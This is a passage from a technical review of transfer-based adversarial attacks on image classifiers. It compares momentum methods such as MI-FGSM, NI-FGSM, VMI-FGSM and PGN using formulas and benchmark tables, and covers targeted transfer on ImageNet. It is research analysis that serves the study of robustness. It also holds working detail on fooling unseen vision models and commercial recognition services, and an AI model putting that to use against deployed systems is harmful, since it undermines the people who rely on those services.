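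The original tests don't distinguish between these three explanations. When Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2, transfer from Inception v3 peaked at around μ = 1. Any of the three could produce this result, since giving past gradients more weight would make the steps steadier and the perturbation larger at the same time.

"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" reports that the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, its measure of steadiness, is higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. But momentum makes this almost inevitable. With μ = 1, the tenth running sum is the ninth plus one more gradient. Even if all ten gradients were equally long and orthogonal, the cosine between the last two sums would be √(9/10), or about 0.95. The test confirms that momentum steadies the steps, but not that steadier steps cause the better transfer.

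A third test varied the number of steps from 1 to 10. I-FGSM's examples transferred less often as the number of steps rose, while MI-FGSM's transfer rate stayed high, and the paper presented this as proof that iterative attacks overfit. However, the step size was ε/T, so adding steps also made each step smaller.

### Larger perturbations

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) tested the size explanation directly in *Measuring the Transferability of $\ell_\infty$ Attacks by the $\ell_2$ Norm*. At ε = 16, the root-mean-square change was about 7 levels for PGD and 12 for PGD with momentum, while FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 16. Ten steps of 1.6 levels would give a typical change of 5 if their directions were random and 16 if they all went the same way. Without momentum, many of the steps apparently cancel out.

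The researchers then used seven optimisation methods to attack four source networks, and tested the examples on nine others. They did this in three ways:

1. They stopped every attack once the source's loss reached the same value. Momentum then showed no advantage. It transferred slightly worse than plain gradient descent, and its perturbations were slightly smaller.
2. They rewarded the attacks for making larger perturbations, while still stopping at the same loss. Transfer improved for every method and every source.
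3. They stopped each attack at a root-mean-square change of 15. Almost all the methods then transferred equally well.

The second test is the most convincing because it changes the size of the perturbation while holding the source model's loss constant. The third is weaker than it looks because a root-mean-square change of 15 is close to the maximum of 16. Nearly every pixel must then be near its limit, so the methods can differ in little except the signs. They might still differ at a change of 10. The formula in the paper also adds the gradient without taking its sign, so it is unclear how closely the momentum attack matches MI-FGSM.

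*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) is a larger study of the same question on commercial image-recognition services. It reports a correlation above 0.8 between an attack's error rate and the L2 norm of its perturbations, but at most 0.41 for the L∞ norm. In one test, the researchers moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random until the image fooled their own network or they had tried 1,000 times. Error rates on the four services were between 16.5% and 39.1%, higher than for many gradient attacks with the same L∞ budget. The comparison did not include the momentum method, and the error rates may include some mistakes that the services would have made on clean images.

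Size cannot be the whole explanation, though. No perturbation within an L∞ budget is longer than FGSM's, so if only length mattered, FGSM would transfer best. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Investigating Top-$k$ White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, after finding that I-FGSM can overtake FGSM. The argument is even stronger for momentum, because MI-FGSM's perturbations are probably about a quarter shorter than FGSM's, yet in the original experiment they fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for FGSM. Size may explain much of MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM, but not its lead over FGSM.

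LI-Boost makes the perturbation locally consistent, much as neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to match. In *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), adding it to MI-FGSM improved transfer from ResNet-50 at every budget from 4 to 14. At ε = 8, 10 and 12, the combination transferred better than plain MI-FGSM did with a budget 2 levels larger. The paper concludes that the gain comes from better use of the budget, not from larger perturbations.

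This is good evidence that structure matters, but size may also contribute. MI-FGSM normally leaves part of its budget unused. If its root-mean-square change is three quarters of ε, as the figure of 12 out of 16 suggests, it would be about 7.5 at ε = 10. LI-Boost could reach 8 at ε = 8, so its perturbations might still be slightly larger by this measure. Comparing root-mean-square changes as well as budgets would settle this.

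### Step size and number of steps

Zhang and colleagues also varied the step size and the number of steps separately, whereas the original step-count test had varied them together. Using examples made on ResNet-50 at ε = 16, they found that adding steps of a fixed size improved I-FGSM's transfer until it passed FGSM and levelled off. With the number of steps fixed, larger steps also improved transfer, particularly when there were few steps. They concluded that I-FGSM had transferred badly because it took too few steps, not too many.

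This is a serious problem for the simple version of the overfitting account, in which more steps fit the source more closely and so transfer worse. With ten steps of ε/10, a pixel that reverses direction even once can't reach its limit, but with more steps of the same size it still can. Part of MI-FGSM's advantage may therefore come from the conventional choice of α = ε/T, which leaves I-FGSM short of the limit at every pixel that reverses.

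Gao and colleagues found something similar by multiplying the usual step size by factors of up to 10. Larger steps generally improved I-FGSM's transfer but had no obvious effect on MI-FGSM's. They saw this as a sign that momentum already stabilises the attack. MI-FGSM may also already push pixels close to their limits, so that larger steps can't move them much further.

Taking more steps does not always improve transfer. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested targeted attacks with ε = 20. When each step was 5 levels, attacks with many steps transferred worse than attacks with few. The best step size was about 15, and with large steps, adding more of them improved transfer. The paper suggests that small steps settle into a solution specific to the source model, while large ones keep exploring. Overfitting may therefore be a real effect that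 depends on the step size and the attacker's goal.

Past gradients can also set the length of each pixel's step without setting its direction. Dividing a pixel's current gradient entry by the typical size of its earlier entries makes a weak reversal produce a short step back instead of a full one. *Adapting Step-size* (2023) nearly doubled I-FGSM's transfer success this way and concluded that adapting the step size helps almost as much as changing the direction, which suggests that steady directions are not essential for transfer.

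Tao and colleagues later reported a much less encouraging result. When attacks built on ResNet-34 were transferred to Inception v3, their version, based on the AdaGrad optimiser, raised I-FGSM's success rate only from 20.6% to 21.4%, while MI-FGSM reached 36.8%. The two papers' methods average past gradients differently, which might explain the contrast. Still, the claim that step length can replace momentum is hard to accept without a direct comparison.

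### Better maxima on the source

A stronger white-box attack is evidently not enough to improve transfer. Tao and colleagues' comparison includes APGD and AutoAttack, which were built to optimise the source model's loss more reliably. From ResNet-34 to Inception v3, APGD succeeded on 20.8% of the images and AutoAttack on 20.7%, practically the same as I-FGSM's 20.6%, even though APGD has its own form of momentum. If I-FGSM transferred badly because it gets stuck at poor local maxima, these better optimisers should have transferred better.

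A modified version of the local-maximum explanation could still be correct. Adversarial examples might transfer when they reach maxima that several networks share, which are not necessarily the highest ones on the source model. That would fit the ensemble results, but it is difficult to test, because the main way to recognise a shared maximum is to check whether the example transfers.

Tao and colleagues also point out that sign steps of a fixed length may not converge, even on a simple problem. For example, an attack that tries to maximise −x² from x = 0.5 with steps of length 1 moves to −0.5, then back to 0.5, and never reaches the maximum at 0. Their alternative, AdaMI, divides MI-FGSM's running sum by the typical size of the earlier sums and gradually shortens the steps. They prove that it converges when the loss is concave (dome-shaped). They justify this assumption by saying that the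 permitted region is small, but a network's loss can bend considerably within it, as the experiments on catastrophic overfitting showed.

In practice, AdaMI raised transfer to Inception v3 only from 36.8% to 38.4%, so poor convergence doesn't seem to reduce MI-FGSM's transfer much. The changes to the images also became slightly more visible. Tao and colleagues measured visibility with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features a network extracts from two sets of images and is higher when the sets differ more. It was 11.7 for I-FGSM, 30.3 for MI-FGSM and 34.6 for AdaMI. Better transfer again came with more visible changes, even though the L∞ budget was the same.

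### Interactions between pixels

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, proposed an explanation that doesn't rely on size. They measured how much the changed pixels depend on one another. Let v(S) be the highest wrong logit minus the true class's logit when the attacker applies only the changes in a set S. The average interaction between pairs of changes is

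1/(n − 1) × the average over i of [v(all) − v(all except i) − v(only i) + v(none)]

where n is the number of changed values. For example, suppose v is −2 on the clean image, −1.5 with either of two changes alone, and 1 with both. Each change contributes 0.5 separately, but together they contribute 3, so the interaction is 2. A perturbation like this works only if the network responds to the particular combination, and another network may not.

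The researchers made adversarial examples on two ResNets and two DenseNets and tested them on networks of the other type. Perturbations with stronger interactions transferred worse. Every attack stopped at the same L2 length, so size can't account for the correlation. But the researchers varied the perturbations by changing a penalty on their size, not by adding or removing momentum.

Wang and colleagues offer a proof that momentum reduces interactions. They had to change the attack first, because the original produces perturbations of a different size and interactions are sensitive to size. Their version drops the sign function and the normalisation, and follows the plain average of all the gradients so far. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) extends the argument to twelve methods, again usually ignoring the sign and clipping.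 It also assumes that the perturbation hardly changes which units in the network are active. These simplifications remove the operation that turns a weak reversal into a full step backwards, so the proofs are little help in determining how much of MI-FGSM's actual advantage comes from interactions.

Over three steps, the modified attack's perturbation gives the first gradient a weight of 11/6, the second 5/6 and the third 1/3, while an ordinary iterative attack weights them equally. Momentum therefore makes an iterative attack more like a one-step attack, which Wang and colleagues prove has weaker interactions. MI-FGSM similarly favors early gradients. With μ = 1 and ten steps, the first gradient influences every step, while the last influences only one.

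Early gradients might be valuable because they are less specific to the source model. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* suggests that the gradient at the original image is probably the most transferable information an attacker has, since FGSM beat PGD on the commercial services. However, *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) argues that early directions are inaccurate because the running sum of gradients has not settled during the first few steps. Varying the weights of early and late gradients while keeping the perturbation's L2 norm constant would help decide between these views.

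Momentum's benefit also depends on the source network. Gao and colleagues made adversarial examples on three adversarially trained networks, two of which also had layers that denoise their internal features, and transferred them between the three. In all six combinations, I-FGSM beat MI-FGSM by 0.2 to 1.5 points and FGSM by about 10 points. Adversarial training can make the loss more nearly linear around an image, so successive gradients on these networks may already point in similar directions. Few of I-FGSM's steps would then cancel out, leaving little for momentum to correct.

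## Comparisons of later momentum variants under common conditions

Most successors of MI-FGSM keep its running sum and sign step and change only the gradient added to the sum. The papers that introduced them report that they transfer much better than MI-FGSM, but some of these attacks compute 10 or 20 times as many gradients, which could explain much of the improvement. Several benchmarks have since rerun the attacks under common conditions.

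The line of MI-FGSM that the successors change is

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y)/‖∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y)‖₁

### Looking ahead

Part of each MI-FGSM step is settled before the attack computes the new gradient, because the running sum contributes to it anyway. Nesterov's accelerated gradient, an optimisation method from 1983, moves to the point where the running sum leads and computes the gradient there. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, applied this to MI-FGSM and called the result NI-FGSM:

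x̃ₜ = xₜ + α·μ·gₜ

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓ loss(x̃ₜ, y)/‖∇ₓ loss(x̃ₜ, y)‖₁

The image still moves from xₜ, so NI-FGSM computes one gradient per step, as MI-FGSM does. If the slope is about to reverse, NI-FGSM can detect the reversal a step earlier.

As printed, however, the formula's look-ahead jump is tiny. Dividing an Inception v3 gradient by its L1 norm gives its 268,203 entries an average absolute value of 1/268,203. Even after ten steps in the same direction, the jump would change a typical pixel value by less than 0.0001 on the 0–255 scale. The experiments presumably used a different scaling. Dividing by the average absolute entry, for example, would make the first jump about as long as an ordinary step. MI-FGSM doesn't have this problem because it uses only the sign of the running sum.

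Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, suspected that the running sum contains too much old information to be a good guide. Their pre-gradient attack, PI-FGSM, looks ahead along the previous step's gradient only. It also needs just one gradient per step. (Gao and colleagues' patch-wise attack has the same abbreviation but is a different method.)

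### Averaging nearby gradients

The same paper's main proposal, EMI-FGSM, computes gradients at several points along that direction and averages them:

ḡₜ = average over i of ∇ₓ loss(xₜ + cᵢ·ḡₜ₋₁, y)

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ḡₜ/‖ḡₜ‖₁

The coefficients cᵢ are 11 evenly spaced numbers from −7 to 7, so each step requires computing 11 gradients. With a single point, the method reduces to MI-FGSM.

VMI-FGSM samples in random directions instead. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, add a correction v to the current gradient:

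vₜ = (average gradient over 20 noisy copies of xₜ₋₁) − ∇ₓ loss(xₜ₋₁, y)

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + (∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y) + vₜ)/‖∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y) + vₜ‖₁

The noise changes each pixel by up to 1.5ε, which is 24 levels when ε = 16. Each step takes 21 gradients, 20 for the copies and one for the image itself.

The term v, which Wang and He call the gradient variance, is a difference between gradients rather than a statistical variance. If the gradient changes little from one step to the next, ∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y) and −∇ₓ loss(xₜ₋₁, y) nearly cancel, leaving the average gradient over the noisy copies. A recent review, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), gives a formula that evaluates the correction at the current image. The two gradients then cancel exactly, and VMI-FGSM becomes MI-FGSM with an averaged gradient.

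The table gives success rates for examples made on Inception v3 with ε = 16 and ten steps. The VMI-FGSM row comes from Wang and He, who measured 43.6% and 13.1% for MI-FGSM. The other rows come from Wang, Lin and colleagues.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Gradients in ten steps | Inception v4 | Inception v3, ensemble with three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 10 | 44.5% | 13.4% |
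| NI-FGSM | 1 | 10 | 51.9% | 13.4% |
| PI-FGSM (pre-gradient) | 1 | 10 | 60.2% | 14.9% |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 | 110 | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 210 | 71.7% | 32.8% |

PI-FGSM gained almost 16 points on Inception v4 without computing any extra gradients, but looking ahead barely helped against the network with ensemble adversarial training. When Wang and He made the examples on Inception ResNet v2 instead, NI-FGSM did slightly worse than MI-FGSM on all three networks trained this way.

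Random sampling seems to work better against these defended networks than sampling along one direction. Wang, Lin and colleagues tried sampling random points in EMI-FGSM, and transfer fell considerably on ordinary networks but rose slightly on the adversarially trained ones. They suggested that noisy points resemble the examples those networks had seen in training.

### Looking for flat maxima

A sharp peak in the source network's loss may not transfer, because another network's loss surface is slightly different. Suppose the loss near one peak is 4 − 100d², where d is the distance from the peak, and near another it is 3 − d². If both peaks shift by 0.2 on the target network, an example placed at the first source peak has a loss of 0 on the target and one placed at the second has a loss of 2.96, so the lower, flatter peak is the better choice.

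One way to find flat peaks is to penalise the length of the gradient:

maximise loss(x, y) − λ‖∇ₓ loss(x, y)‖

The derivative of the penalty depends on how the gradient changes from place to place. The attacker can estimate it by computing a second gradient, g′, a short distance r along the first one, g. The update then follows

g − (λ/r)(g′ − g)

With λ/r = 0.5, for example, the estimate is 1.5g − 0.5g′. Entries that grow from g to g′ get less weight, and each point needs two gradients instead of one. The gradient norm penalty attack (GNP) and the better-known penalizing gradient norm attack (PGN) both use an estimate of this kind.

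Other attacks search directly for nearby inputs with low loss. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) searches for the small change that lowers the loss most and takes its gradient there, which pushes the attack towards regions where even the lowest loss is high. Maximin expected flatness (MEF) samples several nearby inputs to estimate the lowest loss and reuses some gradients to save computation.

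These methods overlap with VMI-FGSM, because averaging also favours flat peaks. In the example above, the loss averages 2.67 within 0.2 of the sharp peak and 2.99 within 0.2 of the flat one. So if flat-region attacks transfer better than VMI-FGSM, it is hard to tell whether the explicit search for flatness or better sampling is responsible.

### Replacing the sign

The attacks above all move every pixel by the same amount at each step. This step can point well away from the gradient, by about 37 degrees if the gradient's entries follow a bell curve. Over many steps on a curved loss, the attack may therefore drift away from the path it would take if it followed the gradient.

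Fast gradient non-sign methods, proposed in 2021, scale the raw gradient to the length of the sign step and use that instead. The drawback is that a few very large entries can take up most of the step. Later methods compromise between the sign and the raw gradient. I-FGS²M sorts the entries into bands by size and gives each band its own step length, like the steps of a staircase. AdaMSI-FGM adapts the step size and the momentum as it runs. SMI-FGRM compresses the differences in size with a logarithm:

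step = c·sign(g)·σ(z), where z is log₂|g| after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If two gradient entries are 0.5 and 0.001, and the logarithms have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 3, the factors are 0.84 and 0.21. The first pixel then moves four times as far as the second. With the raw gradient, it would move 500 times as far. SMI-FGRM also averages over several sampled points, so it needs several gradients per step.

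### Rankings from one source network

Wang, Ge and colleagues reran more than a hundred transfer attacks. For the gradient-based attacks, they generated adversarial examples on ResNet-50 from 1,000 images, with ε = 16 and ten steps. They tested how well these transferred to three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. The published averages also include results on ResNet-50 itself, where nearly every iterative attack almost always succeeds. The averages below exclude those results.

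| Attack | Gradients per step | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 45.2% | 16.0% | 28.9% |
| I-FGSM | 1 | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| I-FGS²M | 1 | 37.2% | 15.8% | 26.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| NI-FGSM | 1 | 54.9% | 24.7% | 31.4% |
| AdaMSI-FGM | 1 | 54.3% | 25.3% | 31.0% |
| GNP | 2 | 59.5% | 30.1% | 33.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | several | 65.0% | 46.7% | 40.8% |
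| SMI-FGRM | several | 71.9% | 41.9% | 43.7% |
| EMI-FGSM | several | 76.9% | 44.4% | 40.6% |
| RAP | several | 78.9% | 43.1% | 37.6% |
| PGN | several | 86.8% | 67.3% | 57.8% |
| MEF | several | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% |

Momentum's advantage over I-FGSM also holds on vision transformers, which came into use for image classification only after MI-FGSM appeared. But in all three columns of the table, every attack that computes more than one gradient per step beat every attack that computes only one. Wang, Ge and colleagues criticise later papers whose attacks do worse than VMI-FGSM, including the AdaMSI-FGM paper. This is harsh on AdaMSI-FGM, which computes about a twentieth as many gradients as VMI-FGSM.

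The flat-region attacks lead by a wide margin, and MEF is far ahead of the older sampling attacks on vision transformers. GNP's smaller gain suggests that two gradients at one point are not enough. The benchmark doesn't compare PGN or MEF with an attack that simply averages as many gradients, so it remains unclear whether flatness itself explains their lead.

Rescaling the gradient has a small effect by comparison. I-FGS²M improved on I-FGSM by 2 to 8 points. AdaMSI-FGM was at most 5 points better than MI-FGSM, and slightly worse against the defences. SMI-FGRM did much better, but its results are close to those of VMI-FGSM, which samples neighbours and keeps the sign function, so most of SMI-FGRM's advantage probably comes from sampling.

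The success rates on the defences also include images that the models would misclassify without an attack. Against the adversarially trained target, for example, I-FGSM scored 39.7%, MI-FGSM 40.6% and VMI-FGSM 41.9%, but differences this small are weak evidence of how the attacks compare.

Input transformations are usually combined with momentum, because they change the image before the gradient calculation and do not alter the running sum. The diverse inputs method (DI) randomly resizes and pads the image. The translation-invariant method (TI) approximates an average over shifted copies by blurring the gradient. Lin and colleagues' scale-invariant method (SI) averages the gradients of five copies with pixel values multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. They justified this by showing that the loss hardly changes for factors between 0.1 and 1.3, although 1/16 is outside that range. In Wang,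 Ge and colleagues' tests, adding DI to MI-FGSM raised its average success rate to 64.8% on convolutional networks, 40.5% on vision transformers and 38.1% on the defences. These rates are close to those of VMI-FGSM, but MI-FGSM with DI calculates only one gradient per step.

### Equal numbers of gradients

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared VMI-FGSM's correction, variance tuning, with a baseline that adds the same kind of random noise to the image, computes the same number of gradients at each step and averages them. The baseline reduced the target models' accuracy more than variance tuning did, so the correction itself was not what made the attack work. Another baseline, which randomly drops patches of the perturbation, also outperformed an attack that penalises interactions between pixels. This result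 weakens the practical support that the penalty had given to the interaction theory of transfer.

Li and colleagues' benchmark uses ten networks, each in turn as the source with the other nine as targets. Four are vision transformers, and one, MLP-Mixer, uses neither convolution nor attention. All ten correctly classify the 5,000 ImageNet photographs used. Each attack takes 100 steps of size 1 with a budget of ε = 8. The benchmark also keeps each target's normal resizing and cropping, which many earlier tests left out. With ResNet-50 as the source, this raised the targets' average accuracy under I-FGSM from 86.2% to 87.8%.

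They then searched for the best combination of momentum and input transformations. PI-FGSM with random noise, dropped patches, DI and TI did best, cutting average accuracy to 42.42%, compared with 91.58% for plain I-FGSM. Replacing PI-FGSM with NI-FGSM gave 42.45%, and replacing it with MI-FGSM gave 42.46%, so looking ahead no longer gave an advantage.

The choice of source network mattered far more. With the winning combination, average accuracy was 32.7% for examples made on the vision transformer ViT-B, 35.7% for ResNet-50 and 58.6% for Inception v3. Many of the original papers relied heavily on Inception v3, the worst of the ten sources.

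A better baseline can also remove the advantage of attacks outside the momentum family. NAA, which attacks the source model's internal features, lowered average accuracy to 72.7%, compared with 91.6% for I-FGSM. When Li and colleagues added NAA to the winning combination, accuracy was 42.6%, so the attack was slightly weaker than the combination alone.

In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about variance tuning by comparing it with DI, testing each method without momentum. For transfer from Inception v3 to ResNet-50, variance tuning with 20 copies succeeded on 68.6% of the images, while DI succeeded on 65.4% with one copy and 76.5% with 20. DI, which predates both variance tuning and SI, beat them at every number of copies tested.

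An attacker gains more from extra gradients by averaging over varied copies than by running MI-FGSM for longer. Zhao and colleagues found that MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM all reached their best transfer within about ten steps, and that more steps could make it worse. Li and colleagues' use of 100 steps might therefore have disadvantaged momentum, although their random transformations change the gradient at every step and may prevent this decline.

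PI-FGSM did keep its advantage in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which ran it without input transformations. They found that looking ahead along a single previous gradient worked best and that including more made transfer steadily worse. This supports the original argument for PI-FGSM over NI-FGSM. The two benchmarks are compatible if looking ahead and transforming the input correct the same weakness, because an attack that already does one would then gain little from the other.

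### Visible changes and smaller budgets

Zhao and colleagues also measured how visible the changes were. The table gives results for examples made on ResNet-50 at ε = 16. The root-mean-square changes are approximate, converted from the paper's signal-to-noise ratios. Images that are more alike have a higher SSIM and a lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID).

| Attack | Gradients per image | Inception v3 | ViT-B | Root-mean-square change | SSIM | FID |
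|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50 | 43.6% | 21.2% | 10.0 | 0.714 | 33.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 55.8% | 31.4% | 14.6 | 0.576 | 47.6 |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 12.7 | 0.619 | 47.6 |
| PI-FGSM (pre-gradient) | 10 | 66.0% | 33.3% | 12.8 | 0.619 | 50.1 |
| Variance tuning | about 250 | 67.1% | 35.9% | 11.0 | 0.693 | 51.9 |
| DI | 250 | 69.8% | 36.9% | 10.2 | 0.713 | 66.1 |

MI-FGSM's perturbations were almost 50% larger than PGD's, and its SSIM was the lowest in the table. This supports the view that momentum improves transfer partly by using more of the budget. But larger perturbations are not necessary for better transfer. DI transferred better than MI-FGSM with perturbations about the same size as PGD's, and PI-FGSM also beat MI-FGSM on both targets with smaller perturbations.

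DI's images are as close to the originals as PGD's when measured by SSIM, but they are the worst of the six when measured by FID. A transferable attack disturbs the network features that FID compares, so a high FID may partly reflect successful transfer. Zhao and colleagues asked ten graduate students to judge 3,000 pairs of altered images from all 24 attacks in the study. The students rated the attacks that use a trained image generator as the most visible, in line with most of the measures.

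Looking ahead made little difference on ViT-B, where the success rates of MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM differed by about two points. About five points of each rate come from images that ViT-B misclassified even without an attack. An adversarially trained target misclassified 22.2% of the clean images and between 22.4% and 22.8% of the images under each of the three attacks.

Absolute success rates also depend heavily on the budget. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that the usual untargeted test at ε = 16 can overestimate how well attacks transfer, because the results depend strongly on the protocol and the source network. At ε = 4, the strongest attack it compared had an average success rate of only 14.3%. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, halving the budget from 16 to 8 reduced MI-FGSM's success on ViT-B from 31.4% to 17.3%, and its lead over PGD from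 about 10 points to less than 5.

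## Experiments on transfer to a chosen class

The success rates in the last two sections count any wrong answer as a success. Success is much rarer when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer from a network whose weights they don't have. For several years researchers thought such attacks hardly ever worked on ImageNet, partly because they stopped the attacks too soon.

### The first ImageNet tests

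In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) selected 100 ImageNet photographs that three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all classified correctly. For each photograph they chose a target class with a very different meaning, such as "rose hip" for a dog sled.

They attacked one network at a time, using 100 steps of the Adam optimiser to lower the cross-entropy loss for the target class. They set no limit on the perturbation, and its root-mean-square size was about 23 levels out of 255, larger than any attack with ε = 16 can produce. They then measured the matching rate, the share of examples that another network assigned to the target class.

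The source network assigned every targeted example to its target class. The other networks did so for between 0% and 4% of the examples, and larger perturbations didn't raise that rate. Untargeted examples with perturbations of about the same size fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time.

One-step attacks usually failed to produce the target class even on the source network. They can only move the image along a single line, and few classes lie on it. Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the plane formed by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. Each network assigned only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 classes across the whole plane. This is only one plane through one photograph, but it is consistent with the failure of the one-step attacks.

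The maps also suggest why errors transfer much better than target classes. The regions around the original photograph where the networks were correct had similar boundaries, so an image that left one region would usually leave the others too. Farther out, the networks gave different wrong labels. An untargeted attack only has to leave the correct region, while a targeted one has to reach a point that both networks assign to the same wrong class.

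If this is right, transfer should get worse as the target becomes more specific. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) makes this argument about speech recognition. An attacker on CIFAR-10 chooses from 10 labels, while an attacker targeting a five-word transcription chooses from about 10²⁶ possibilities.

### Several sources

Liu and colleagues then attacked four networks together and tested the examples on the fifth. They averaged the four predicted probabilities of the target class and minimised

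−ln(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃ + α₄p₄)

where pᵢ is network i's probability for the target and the weights αᵢ are equal.

| Target network | Best matching rate from one source | Matching rate from the other four |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The perturbations were larger, about 30 levels, but that probably doesn't explain the improvement, since larger perturbations hadn't helped with a single source network. The ResNet results overstate how well the attack transfers, because each ensemble contained two other ResNets. The sources included no network closely related to VGG-16 or GoogLeNet, so the lower rates on those two are a better guide to attacking an unfamiliar network.

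### Targeted MI-FGSM

Dong and colleagues adapted their momentum method to a chosen class by computing the loss for that class and subtracting the step. Their printed formula for the running sum is

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + loss(xₜ, y_target)/‖∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y_target)‖₁

The numerator is missing its gradient symbol. As printed, the formula adds the same number to every pixel's entry. With a loss of 6 and a gradient of (0.3, −0.1), for example, it would add 15 to both entries, although the gradient says that the two pixels should move in opposite directions. The paper's untargeted formula has the symbol, and the text describes the sum as an accumulated gradient. The intended method is therefore

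gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y_target)/‖∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y_target)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α·sign(gₜ₊₁)

In the example, this adds (0.75, −0.25).

Dong and colleagues considered targeted transfer from a single source impossible on ImageNet, so they attacked six of their seven networks together and tested on the seventh. They used 20 steps and a perturbation limit of ε = 48, three times the limit in their untargeted attacks. For the L2 attacks, they limited the perturbation's L2 norm to that of a perturbation that changes every value by 48 levels.

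| Target network | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Iterative FGM (L2) | MI-FGM (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 9.0% | 17.6% | 17.8% | 21.0% |
| Inception v4 | 7.0% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 7.3% | 16.1% | 16.4% | 21.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.3% | 11.4% | 9.2% | 17.4% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three networks | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with four networks | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
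| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

Momentum more than doubled the average L∞ success rate on the four ordinary networks, from 6.7% to 15.2%. The untargeted attack still did much better, fooling the same four networks 70% to 88% of the time with a third of the perturbation limit and only three source networks. The one-step attacks never succeeded more than 0.7% of the time, even on the source networks.

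### The shrinking gradient

Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, blamed the loss function for poor transfer to a chosen class. The cross-entropy derivative for the target's logit is p − 1, where p is the target's probability. It goes from −0.90 at p = 0.10 to −0.01 at p = 0.99, so the gradient becomes about 90 times weaker as the attack succeeds on the source model. In an untargeted attack, the gradient instead grows as the true class loses probability.

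MI-FGSM's normalisation should cancel the gradient's shrinkage. Li and colleagues objected that normalising gives a weak, uninformative gradient as much influence as a strong one. They also found that the perturbations in the last few steps pointed in almost the same direction, which they called noise curing, but momentum makes this almost inevitable in untargeted attacks too.

Their remedy has two parts. They left out the normalisation and chose a loss whose gradient grows near the target, based on distance in the Poincaré ball, a model of non-Euclidean geometry:

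d(u, v) = arccosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖²/((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Here u is the vector of logits divided by its L1 norm, and v has a 1 for the target class and 0 for the others. Distances grow without limit towards the edge of the ball. Along a line from the centre, the distance from 0 to 0.5 is 1.10, while the much shorter stretch from 0.9 to 0.99 measures 2.35. Since v lies exactly on the edge, Li and colleagues subtracted 0.0001 from it to keep the distance finite. In their test on ten images, the gradient grew only mildly. With 1,000 classes, the scaled logits usually lie near the centre of the ball, where the geometry is almost Euclidean.

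They also added a triplet loss, which pulls the image towards the target class and away from the true one:

max(0, D(target) − D(true) + γ), where D(class) = 1 − |class logit|/‖all logits‖₂

In the earlier softmax example, the logits were 5.1 for car, 3.2 for cat and −1.7 for frog. If cat is the target, D is 0.489 for cat and 0.185 for car. With the paper's margin of γ = 0.007, the loss is 0.311. It reaches zero once the cat logit slightly exceeds the car logit, so it mainly affects the early part of an attack. Its weight in the total loss was 0.01.

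Li and colleagues used momentum with diverse inputs (DI) to attack five ordinary networks with ε = 16 and 20 steps, then tested on a sixth. The average success rate over six choices of target network was 29.1% with cross-entropy, 35.9% with the Poincaré distance and 38.0% with both new terms. The cross-entropy baseline was about twice as successful as Dong and colleagues' attack, with an ε a third as large. Dong and colleagues didn't use diverse inputs, and half or nearly half of their source networks had ensemble adversarial training, so either difference could explain the gap.

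### A simpler loss and more steps

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, replaced all this with the target's logit:

loss = −z_target

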